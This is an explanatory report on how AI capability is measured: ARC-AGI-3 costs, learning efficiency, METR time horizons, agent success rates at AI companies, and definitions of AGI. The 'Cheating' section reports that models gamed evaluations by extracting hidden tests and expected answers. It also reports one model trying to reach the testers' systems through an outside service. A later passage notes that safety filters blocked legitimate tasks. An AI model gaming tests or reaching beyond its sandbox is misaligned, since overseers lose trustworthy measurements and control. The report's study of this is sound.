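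Similar doubts apply to the games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 than on ARC-AGI-3. It did very well on a game built from common mechanics, stating the hidden rules before its first move, but scored below Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning considers this consistent with training on similar games. Witness is a small test by one person, and these results concern Opus 5 rather than Astra.

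A skill gained through this kind of practice can still be useful, but the model had more experience than its move count suggests, and Chollet's definition requires counting that experience. The human testers had practice too, since most adults have played some video games, but they had played far fewer than millions.

The most informative result would be a leading model's first score on a new kind of task, before developers could prepare for it. ARC-AGI-3 provided one such result in March 2026, when skill with the grids of ARC-AGI-2 carried over very little to the new games. Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 by February, yet no model reached 1% on ARC-AGI-3. The standard harness probably understated the models' ability, but tripling the best score would still give only 1.5%.

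Astra's skill with games may carry over better, but confirming this would require testing Astra on other unfamiliar problems. ARC Prize notes that its games are fully predictable and have fixed goals, unlike most situations outside a test. It does not claim that Astra is generally intelligent.

### Cost per task

ARC Prize paid its testers $115 for a 90-minute session, in which they tried about nine games, plus $5 for each game they completed. That comes to about $12.78 per attempted game before the bonus. The run in which Astra scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game.

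Some people failed, so the cost per completed game was higher than the cost per attempt. Even if only two of the ten people who tried a game completed it, the minimum the rules allowed, each completion would have cost about $69, a fifth of Astra's price.

The same rate of pay gives a rough human cost for the older puzzles.

| Test | Person, per attempt | AI system, per task |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | $0.64 | $1.88 (Claude Opus 4.6, 93.0%) |
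| ARC-AGI-2 | $6.39 | $13.62 (Gemini 3 Deep Think, 84.6%) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | $12.78 | $342 (GPT-6 Astra, 99.9%) |

The costs of running AI systems on the first two tests date from early 2026, and these costs fall quickly. OpenAI's o3 cost about $4,500 per ARC-AGI-1 puzzle. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at less than $12 per puzzle. Vahdati and colleagues attribute most of that fall to running fewer attempts in parallel. Alberto calls GPT-5.6's cost on both grid tests negligible.

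Vahdati and colleagues ask whether developers are closing the gap in reasoning or "merely masking it with scale". Their survey includes some evidence that scale isn't essential for the easier puzzles. CompressARC, a network with just 76,000 parameters, solved 20–34% of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles by training on each puzzle at the time of solving it, without first learning from a large collection. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, the winner of a 2025 contest with tight limits on computing power scored only 24%, after training on hundreds of thousands of artificial examples.

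Counting actions also leaves out the thinking done between them. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on that contest, treats using few actions as the same thing as learning efficiently. But a system can compute for any length of time between moves without losing points. The human testers had about 20 minutes per game and earned a bonus for finishing rather than for using few actions, so some may have pressed keys freely to see what happened. So although Astra learned from fewer actions than people did, it did not necessarily learn with less effort.

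### A child's words and a model's words

The amount of language that people and models learn from gives another measure of efficiency. Alex Warstadt and colleagues, who started the BabyLM Challenge in 2023, estimate that a child has heard fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on about 15 trillion tokens. At three quarters of a word per token, the ratio is

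15 × 10^12 × 0.75 / 10^8 ≈ 112,000.

At the child's rate, hearing that many words would take about 1.5 million years.

The ratio overstates how much more text a model needs to learn a language, because Llama also learned law, chemistry, programming and several other languages from those words. Entrants to the BabyLM Challenge had to train networks on 100 million words or fewer. The winning design did better on the contest's tests of grammar and understanding than some models trained on trillions of words, though it went over its training text many times. But none of these small networks could hold a conversation the way a 13-year-old can.

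Children also learn from what they see and touch. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued that a four-year-old has taken in more data through the eyes than a language model gets from text. Sight surely helps, but children born blind also learn to speak fluently, so sight can't explain most of the difference.

A stronger reply is that a child does not start from nothing. Evolution shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years, and one could regard a model's training as a replacement for both evolution and childhood. But evolution has to pass on its results through the genome, which has about three billion letters. At two bits per letter, that is roughly 750 megabytes for the whole body. Llama's training text is tens of thousands of times larger. The genome also cannot contain English or Japanese, since a baby learns whichever language it hears. Evolution must therefore supply mostly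 a good way of learning, with some built-in expectations about the world.

The reply shows that the ratio of 112,000 compares two learners with unequal starts. The child is still efficient, because it learns the words and facts from far less text. A fairer comparison takes an adult and a trained model as they are and measures how much experience each needs to learn something new. ARC-AGI-3 does this for skills that take about 20 minutes to learn, whereas most jobs take months or years.

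### Why a model in use does not keep learning

A model's weights, the strengths of its connections, normally stay fixed once it is in use, because answering a question does not involve the correction step used in training. Developers could keep training a model on its daily work, but thousands of customers share the same weights, so one customer's secrets or deliberate falsehoods could reach the others. The changed model would also need new safety tests.

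Networks also tend to lose old skills as they learn new ones, because the same connections serve many purposes. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to other numbers, then taught it to add two. It quickly forgot how to add one. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Developers of large models reduce it by mixing old material with new, which makes each update slower and more expensive.

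Agents instead keep notes. The harness saves what the model writes about a project and later puts the notes, or the parts a search retrieves, back into the context window. Notes work well for facts and instructions, such as which files are out of date or how a client likes her reports, but they are a poor substitute for practice. A trainee who forgot each day's work overnight could run an office from a good diary, but she would have trouble learning to judge which clients were likely to pay late, because much of that judgement comes from cases she never thought to write down.

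Researchers have made some progress on changing a model's weights without erasing what it already knows. In October 2025, Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a model new facts and then tested it on general questions it had been able to answer before. Ordinary training reduced its score by 89%. A method that changed only the small part of the network most relevant to the new facts reduced it by 11%, and the model learned the facts equally well.

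In January 2026, Idan Shenfeld and colleagues used a model as its own teacher. One copy answered after seeing a worked example, and the researchers trained another copy to give the same kind of answer without the example. Because the model was learning from its own answers, the training disrupted its existing abilities less. It learned several skills one after another without getting worse at the earlier ones.

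Cursor, which makes a code editor, said in 2025 that it retrained the model behind its typing suggestions several times a day, based on which suggestions users accepted. That model does one narrow task, gets an immediate signal of success, and learns from all its users together. The research results are promising, but they cover only short sequences of lessons and fall far short of how an employee learns from years of varied work and remembers why a particular project failed.

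### Knowing when one is wrong

To learn from experience, a person also has to notice when something isn't working. This is part of what psychologists call metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. Mineault and colleagues propose metacognition as one of the main abilities that AI systems lack. They asked leading models from late 2025 to build a web application for practising three simple chess endings. The models wrote competent code for the board but usually included impossible positions, such as one where Black was in check on White's turn. The programs had imported a chess library that could have detected the mistake, but after repeated failures, the coding agent Claude Code continued with the same approach instead of using the library.

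As with emotional intelligence, the researchers blame a lack of training data on what people were thinking. They suggest training models on eye movements, recordings of people thinking aloud, and brain activity, but nobody has yet shown that this would fix the problem.

The chess example covers one task and models that are now about a year old, and the researchers expected that newer models might solve it. Astra's habit of checking its predictions in the maze game looks like the behaviour the chess models lacked. OpenAI's models have also become more willing to leave factual questions unanswered, which requires some estimate of what they know.

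There are still few measurements that could settle how large the gap is. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) divide human cognition into ten abilities and find large gaps in the available benchmarks for four of them, including learning and metacognition. They propose giving private tests of each ability to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, under the same conditions.

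## Long tasks and whole jobs

Most of the tests described so far last minutes or hours, while an employee may spend weeks on one project. The evaluation organisation METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete. On METR's tests, the best systems' horizons have grown from minutes to many hours in about three years. Records of how AI companies use their own agents give much shorter horizons.

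### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first times people on each task. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or computer security to finish as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agent, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. One of the longer tasks, described in Marcus's *The latest AI scaling graph*, is to write a program that matches payments made in different currencies and time zones without processing any of them twice. It takes people an average of 23 hours 37 minutes.

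An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve gives the agent's chance of success, p, at a task that takes people a time t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b).

Here h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent works on it, and agents usually finish several times faster than people. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average, and it varies from task to task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

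METR's estimates for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, are at least 16 hours at 50% and 3 hours 6 minutes at 80%. A success rate of 80% means that (t / h)^b is 1/4, so b is about 0.84. For 95%, (t / h)^b has to be 1/19, which gives

t = 16 hours × (1/19)^(1/0.84) ≈ half an hour.

An employer who can accept at most one failure in twenty should therefore consider Mythos Preview suitable for half-hour tasks rather than 16-hour ones, at least for tasks like METR's.

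The half-hour figure for the 95% horizon is an extrapolation. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. The same caution applies at 95%. The 50% horizon of 16 hours is also only a lower bound. If it were 32 hours and the 80% horizon stayed the same, the curve would be flatter and the 95% horizon would fall to about 13 minutes. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* gives the 80% horizon as four hours, which would raise the 95% horizon to about 50 minutes.

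The rate of growth is also uncertain. METR (2026) found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. Its tests then had 228 tasks, 31 of which took eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so the tests gave little evidence of where it would start to fail. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours on these tasks are unreliable.

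### Who did the tasks, and what they were

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the measure is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace office workers. He objects partly that the tasks are too tidy. A program scores every result, the agent rarely has to deal with anyone else, a single mistake seldom ruins the task, and little changes unless the agent changes it. METR's researchers also listed these differences and scored the tasks for "messiness". In their original study, from March 2025, no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Those models are now old, but the result showed that horizons depend heavily on what kind of task METR includes.

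Witkin also objects to how METR measured the time people need for each task. METR had about three successful attempts per task, mostly by people recruited through its staff's professional contacts. It paid them $50 to $100 an hour, so slow workers could earn more. It also paid bonuses for finishing and for being the fastest, which should have offset some of the incentive to work slowly.

If people took twice as long as necessary on every task, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. Leaked answers are a bigger problem for the trend, because newer models may have seen more of them. Witkin checked 35 groups of related tasks and found that 11 had public solutions.

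METR agrees that its times are probably too long, but for a different reason. Its contractors are new to each task, like a new employee or a freelancer, while someone who already works on a project knows where everything is. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to two hours of a newcomer's time.

### Cheating

Keeping the questions private prevents a model from memorising the answers, but the model may still find them during the test. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model did this so often that METR could not settle on a horizon. According to Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy*, the model submitted unfinished work containing code that revealed the hidden tests, and extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

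| How METR scored attempts that involved cheating | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures | about 11.3 hours |
| Left out | about 71 hours |
| As successes | more than 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. An employer would count cheating as failure, because a program that only appears to work is useless. But counting it that way may understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to do the task without cheating. Leaving those attempts out probably overstates it, because cheating is likely to be most common on tasks the model can't otherwise do.

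In July, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that every model it had tested for cheating had tried to cheat. One wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's testing systems. METR uses software to flag suspicious attempts and has several people review them. This catches some cheating but makes the results depend on the reviewers' judgement.

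### Tasks that require judgement

Most long-task benchmarks leave out work that a program can't easily score, such as coming up with an idea for a research project. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, presents METR's attempt to include such work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding.

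In one of the new tasks, models had to design tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another, models rated the quality of philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had also used a collection of rated conceptual arguments in September, when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release (METR, 2026).

These are useful counterexamples to the idea that a system with a 16-hour horizon can do anything a person can do in 16 hours. But there are only two, and both are close to METR's own work. The people who judged whether a test design was useful are professional test designers, so they apply a high standard that an average programmer might not have met either.

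The models are also improving at this work. Newsroom America reports that METR rated the newest ones, such as Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year earlier were "clearly below" it. Presumably, a design can meet a minimum standard and still not be one METR would use. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects that trends will remain difficult to establish for work that is hard to check.

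Epoch AI found a similar division in its data. Progress had sped up mostly on benchmarks in programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning because their answers can be checked. Epoch AI cautioned that progress in other abilities may not have sped up in the same way.

### Agents inside AI companies

AI companies can see how often agents succeed at real work their staff need done. The 46% success rate mentioned earlier, for two- to four-hour research tasks at OpenAI, is for October. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the March rate at 23%, and estimates that success on four- to eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35% over the same months. Success rates differed greatly by kind of work.

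| Kind of work | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Starting training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run models | 25% |

The rates for technical questions and environments come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report on the same data. Some of these kinds of work probably take longer, which could explain part of the spread in the rates. Mistakes can also be hard to spot, and TechRadar reports that work that looks finished may need substantial correction.

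Naam uses these records to argue that METR's horizons are badly misleading about real work. He calculates that agents can handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with an 80% success rate. The Google figure comes from a chart that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for unclear or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. By his calculation, METR-style horizons for current models are 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure.

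### Nine minutes or several hours

The success rates OpenAI published for the two ranges of task length are enough for a rough version of Naam's calculation. If each range is represented by its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, a curve of the same form as METR's passes through both points.

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
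| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October result matches Naam's figure, but this may be partly luck, because both ranges are far longer than 16 minutes. If the 35% were two points higher or lower, the 80% horizon would be between about 10 and 24 minutes. Still, these success rates are hard to reconcile with an 80% horizon of several hours.

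The same calculation supports Naam's claim that reliable performance is improving slowly. The 80% horizon barely rose in seven months, while the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to recent estimates of four months from METR's data.

The factor of 33 is much less certain. Naam compared OpenAI's records with a horizon projected from Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, rather than with one METR had measured. The projection is based on the assumption that five more points double the 80% horizon. The measured value for Mythos Preview, 3 hours 6 minutes, is about 12 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. OpenAI's staff were using newer models by October, so a like-for-like gap would probably be larger than 12, but nobody has measured it.

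Much of that gap may come from using different people's times. Naam mentions estimates that an expert in a particular field can finish some of METR's tasks up to ten times as fast as the contractors. If OpenAI's estimates describe its own researchers, who know the company's code, a 16-minute task for them might take a contractor as long as 2 hours 40 minutes. That alone would nearly close the gap with Mythos Preview. But tenfold is an upper estimate, and even that would not close the gap with Naam's projected horizon of almost nine hours.

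Unclear requests can also make progress look slower than it is, because those that are impossible as written limit the success rate however good the agents become. Suppose one request in ten is impossible, so that even a perfect agent would succeed at only 90%. Counting only the possible requests, the October success rates would be 51% and 39%, and the 80% horizon would rise from 16 minutes to 26. The March horizon would rise only from 13 minutes to 15. Impossible requests also occur in real work, where a good employee would notice the problem and ask.

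OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved. If staff now hand over harder or vaguer tasks, the success rates understate the improvement. But staff may also avoid giving agents work they expect the agents to fail at, which would make the success rates higher than they would be on a random sample of the job's tasks. Giving old and new agents the same past assignments would remove much of this uncertainty.

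Naam is right that nobody should take a METR horizon as the length of assignment an agent can handle unsupervised. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI also acknowledges that its models do worse on its employees' tasks than on METR's original ones. But the records do not show that agents are 33 times less capable than the tests suggest, because differences in context, clarity and choice of task could account for much of the gap.

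### Why small errors add up

In 2025, when horizons were about an hour, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that agents often had the skill and knowledge for each step of a task but had trouble putting a long sequence together. By the calculation used earlier for multi-step programming, an agent that makes a fatal mistake in a fraction e of its steps will complete a task of n steps with probability

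(1 − e)^n.

An agent with a 5% error rate at each step would finish only 8% of fifty-step tasks. To finish half of them, it would have to reduce that rate to about 1.4%. Small improvements in reliability can therefore greatly lengthen the tasks an agent can complete.

If this were the full explanation, a model would be equally likely to fail in every hour of a task. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would then have an 80% horizon of 5.2 hours. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is about three hours, so it fails at short tasks more often than a constant failure rate would predict. GPT-5's results suggest why. Some tasks required something it couldn't do at all, and it failed them every time, however short they were.

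Checking can stop errors from accumulating. Suppose an agent checks each step, notices a fraction d of its mistakes, and repeats the step until the check finds nothing wrong. If each new attempt is independent and the check never rejects correct work, the chance that a step ends up right is

(1 − e) / (1 − ed).

With e = 5% and d = 90%, the success rate per step is about 99.5%. The agent would then complete 77% of fifty-step tasks instead of 8%. This would take only about 5% more attempts at each step, plus the work of checking.

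Software suits this method because an agent can run its program, read the error message and restore an earlier version. The UK's AI Security Institute also tests models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 could complete the attack.

The benefit of correcting mistakes disappears if the agent can't recognise them, and checking its own work may not reveal a misunderstanding that also affects the check. In the accounting example described earlier, the model checked that the ledgers agreed but missed the misclassified legal fees. Repeating a step doesn't help if the agent lacks the necessary skill, and it can't undo an action such as sending a payment or deleting the only copy of a file. For some work, it also takes months to find out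 whether it was right. A researcher who chooses an unpromising question may not find out until the project fails.

### Tests of paid work

The Remote Labor Index uses longer tasks than GDPval, and people judge whether a client would accept the result. The 4% score for freelance projects in Epoch AI's comparison of three benchmarks comes from this index. That score is from February 2026 and is too old to describe current models.

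*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports results on a newer benchmark covering 11 fields in which its makers think advanced AI will earn the most, including chip design, law, finance and biology. The best model overall, Opus 5.5, scored 12%, and nearly all models scored exactly zero on the finance and legal tasks. GPT-6 Astra led in research on improving AI, and Gemini 4 Carbon led in biology.

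These scores are a poor measure of how far models are behind people. Like the makers of APEX-Accounting, Kan and colleagues wanted tasks that current models usually fail, and they mention a success rate below 20% as an example. A lawyer might do well on the legal tasks but would probably score close to zero on chip design. The finance and law tasks were too hard to separate the models, so the zeros don't show which model is closest to being useful in those fields.

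Safety measures also lower some of the scores. Software that blocks dangerous requests sometimes stopped Opus 5.5 and Astra from working on tasks in biology, computer security or AI alignment (making AI systems behave as intended). A blocked task is as useless to a customer as a failed one. Kan and colleagues suspect that Gemini's lead in biology comes partly from weaker blocking.

### From tasks to jobs

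METR gives several reasons why an eight-hour horizon would not let AI take over every job with an eight-hour day. It times newcomers, and it takes its tasks mostly from programming and related fields. Like contest problems, these tasks have clear instructions and a definite measure of success. METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole rather than by automatic tests. Lee adds that tasks at work often depend on one another and that goals can change during a project.

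An agent can still make a team much more productive without being able to do anyone's job. OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team. If a team would do equally well with the agents and 60% of its members, each remaining person would be doing the work of about 1.7 people (1 / 0.6). Answers to a hypothetical question are weak evidence of productivity, especially from people who enjoy using the tools, but they suggest that the agents are useful overall despite their failures.

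Failures matter less when people can discard them quickly. By mid-October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once. If four agents made independent attempts at a task with a 35% success rate, at least one would succeed 82% of the time. The true figure would be lower because agents based on the same model tend to fail at the same tasks. Somebody would also still have to identify the successful attempt.

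METR has also tried to measure the effect on a whole company, spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on easily measured tasks. The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR's best guess was that AI help with research accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

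Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure from the public version, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgement. The estimate is also recent and has changed. Six weeks earlier, METR had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The cause of the acceleration is less well established than the acceleration itself. METR ruled out extra computing power as the main cause, but Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that found faster growth in spending and other resources explains much of it.

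If METR is right, agents that often fail at four-hour tasks have helped nearly double the pace of one company's research. This is possible because researchers choose what to delegate and which results to keep. OpenAI's staff said the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra still came mostly from people, although one researcher said an agent had suggested some important ideas. Another thought he was better than the agents at telling which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all confident this would last.

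## Judging general human-level intelligence

Researchers call a machine artificial general intelligence (AGI) if it matches people across the whole range of mental abilities. To decide whether a system qualifies, they have to choose which abilities count, whom to compare it with, and whether strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. Two people who make these choices differently can accept the same test results and still disagree about whether a system is AGI.

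The term "artificial general intelligence" has had more than one meaning from the start. Burnell and colleagues trace it to Mark Gubrud, who in 1997 described systems usable in almost any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. In 2001 Shane Legg independently suggested it for a book that stressed learning to solve new problems. Definitions still differ on whether a system must already be able to perform tasks or only be able to learn them. Mitchell (2024), in *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, writes that many AI practitioners view intelligence very differently from the scientists who study it in people and animals.

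### Ten scores and a total

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI system that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of data on which mental test scores tend to rise and fall together. The ten domains are worth 10 points each, and a total of 100 means AGI.

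| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models. Current systems would probably score higher, at least on reasoning and vision, but they have no official score.

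GPT-5 writes far faster than any person, yet it gets only 3 points for speed, which it earned for reading, writing and arithmetic. It got nothing for the other seven speed tests, which include reacting to a signal and moving a mouse pointer. It also gets no extra points for writing a hundred times as fast as a person, because each ability has a maximum score.

The total also depends on how the list divides abilities into domains. Three of the ten domains concern memory. If they were one domain, scored by their average, GPT-5 would get 65% instead of 57% with the same answers. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable, and they recommend reporting all ten scores because a system could total 90% and still be unable to store memories at all.

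The paper gives no human baseline for the full set of tests. Its sample questions include the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule and an integral that many graduates could not solve. A total of 100 therefore requires mastering everything on the list, and a typical well-educated adult would presumably score lower.

### Averages, minimums and passing marks

Suppose one system scores 100 on eight of ten abilities and 0 on the other two, while another scores 80 on all ten. Both average 80, but most other ways of combining the scores give the two systems different results.

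| Rule | Eight at 100, two at 0 | Ten at 80 | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 80 | 80 | A point gained in one ability makes up for a point lost in another |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 80 | Doubling one ability makes up for halving another, but nothing makes up for a zero |
| Minimum | 0 | 80 | No strength makes up for any weakness |
| Number of abilities at 70 or more | 8 | 10 | Only reaching the passing mark matters |
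| Weights taken from a job | 0 to 100 | 80 | An ability matters as much as the job needs it |

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that the mean hides complete failures. He uses a family of averages,

M_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s_n^p) / n)^(1/p),

where s₁ to s_n are the scores and p sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When p is 1, this is the ordinary mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and as p falls without limit it approaches the minimum. Fourati's own measure averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. It gives GPT-5 24%, compared with 58% by his calculation of the ordinary mean, and GPT-4 7%.

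The 24% depends partly on how Fourati handles zeros. GPT-5's zero for storing memories would make its geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces every zero with 0.0001%, which raises the mean to 16%. Using 0.1% instead would raise it to about 31%. Nobody could measure the difference between those two levels of memory, so such a score gives little information about GPT-5.

Fourati also points out that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, which were 10% to 18%. The match has not lasted, because models have since reached 95% on that test but their connection strengths still normally stay fixed during use, which would leave them weak at storing memories.

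The minimum also fails as a measure of general intelligence, because a generally intelligent person can lack an ability. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months and graduated from Radcliffe College in 1904. She would have scored 0 for vision and hearing, so her mean could have been at most 80. Her minimum would have been 0, the same as for something with no intelligence at all.

Fourati and Hendrycks set the same requirement for AGI, which is a score of 100 in every domain. Because no domain can score above 100, both the mean and the minimum reach 100 only when every domain does. The two rules differ only in how far from AGI they place a system that falls short.

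Weights based on a particular job are more useful to an employer. Prunty and colleagues asked 410 employees in six fields how important various mental abilities were to their work, then combined the answers with the profiles of six AI systems. Their method does not check whether a system reaches the level a task demands. If vision carries a tenth of the weight, a system that cannot see might still score 90% for a job that requires sight. The researchers therefore suggest using the scores to choose what to try out, much as an employer uses an aptitude test before a probationary period.

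### Comparing a system with a range of people

Google DeepMind's framework, by Burnell and colleagues, would place a system within the range of human scores on each of ten faculties, without combining the results into a total. A system in the 70th percentile for reasoning, for example, would do better than 70% of the adults tested. The ten faculties overlap only partly with the list above. They include attention, metacognition and social cognition, and the framework treats speed separately.

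The paper describes a system above the median on all ten faculties as matching at least half of the human sample. That is true for each faculty separately, but far fewer than half of people are above the median on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be. But people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. If every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed bell-shaped distributions, the proportion would be one in 11. A system could therefore fail this test and still have a better profile than most people.

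So far, the framework has no results for a real system. The profiles that Burnell and colleagues published are hypothetical.

An earlier DeepMind proposal, by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues in 2023, rates a system's performance separately from the range of tasks it covers. A "competent" AGI would do at least as well as the median skilled adult on most mental tasks, an "expert" one would reach the 90th percentile, and a "virtuoso" the 99th. A chess engine can be superhuman on this scale, but only as a narrow system. Because the proposal requires competence only on "most" tasks, a system with eight excellent abilities and two missing ones could count as competent if few tasks needed the missing two. Without an agreed list of tasks, supporters and critics can each choose one that suits their case.

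### Definitions based on paid work

Nils Nilsson, an AI pioneer, proposed in 2005 that a machine with human-level intelligence should be able to do the tasks that people are paid for. OpenAI's charter similarly defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Definitions based on paid work don't require a list of mental abilities, and they concern something that matters to nearly everyone.

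How AI compares with people at paid work depends on whether one counts tasks or jobs. If every job consists of ten tasks and a system can do nine of them in each, it can do 90% of paid tasks but cannot do any entire job. The standard also changes over time as machines take over work that people were paid to do. Companies once employed people to do arithmetic all day, but largely stopped when machines could do it.

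Money alone is a worse measure of general intelligence. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly considered defining AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues object that narrow technologies such as the iPhone also earn billions.

### The Epoch index and unequal units

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, without a human baseline. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, explains that it uses a formula similar to the one behind chess ratings:

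score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. If α is 1, a model that scores 88% is two units above the benchmark's difficulty and one that scores 27% is one unit below it, so their capabilities are three units apart. Epoch AI finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the scores at once. This lets it compare models tested on different sets of benchmarks, provided the sets overlap enough.

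The zero point is arbitrary. Epoch AI first gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7, then changed the scale and gave it 150. More seriously, the distances between scores depend on the formula, which treats a rise from 27% to 50% as the same gain in capability as a rise from 50% to 73%, on every benchmark. Lewis argues that the data don't require this assumption, because other curves fit about as well.

The choice of tests adds to the uncertainty, since benchmark developers aim to distinguish between the models available at the time. If new benchmarks covered narrower and narrower ranges of difficulty, the index could show steady progress while real progress slowed. Detecting this with the formula requires assuming that its curve has the same basic shape for every benchmark.

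Epoch AI's scores are about 126 for GPT-4, 150 for GPT-5 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra. They are good evidence that each model was better than the one before, but not that the first improvement was larger than the second. Progress over the same years looks very different when measured by METR's time horizons. If capability were proportional to them, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all the progress before it.

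Simple averages of benchmark scores also stop being comparable when the tests change. The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis averages ten benchmarks. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, version 4.0 of the index replaced three tests that leading models had mostly mastered. Harder tests lower the average even if the models stay the same.

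Unequal units can even change which of two systems has the higher mean score. Suppose system A scores 100 on half of the abilities and 50 on the rest, while system B scores 78 on all of them. B has the higher mean, 78 to 75. Replacing each score s with s²/100 keeps the order of the systems on every ability, but A now has the higher mean, 62.5 to 60.8. We can't tell which ranking is right without knowing which scale has equal units.

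Stretching a test's scale doesn't change how systems and people rank on it, so a system that did better than 70% of people still does. Lewis's argument therefore undermines any claim that GPT-5 was 57% of the way to AGI, but it is a much weaker objection to the claim that a system is better or worse than a stated group of people at a particular ability.

### Is human-level intelligence already here?

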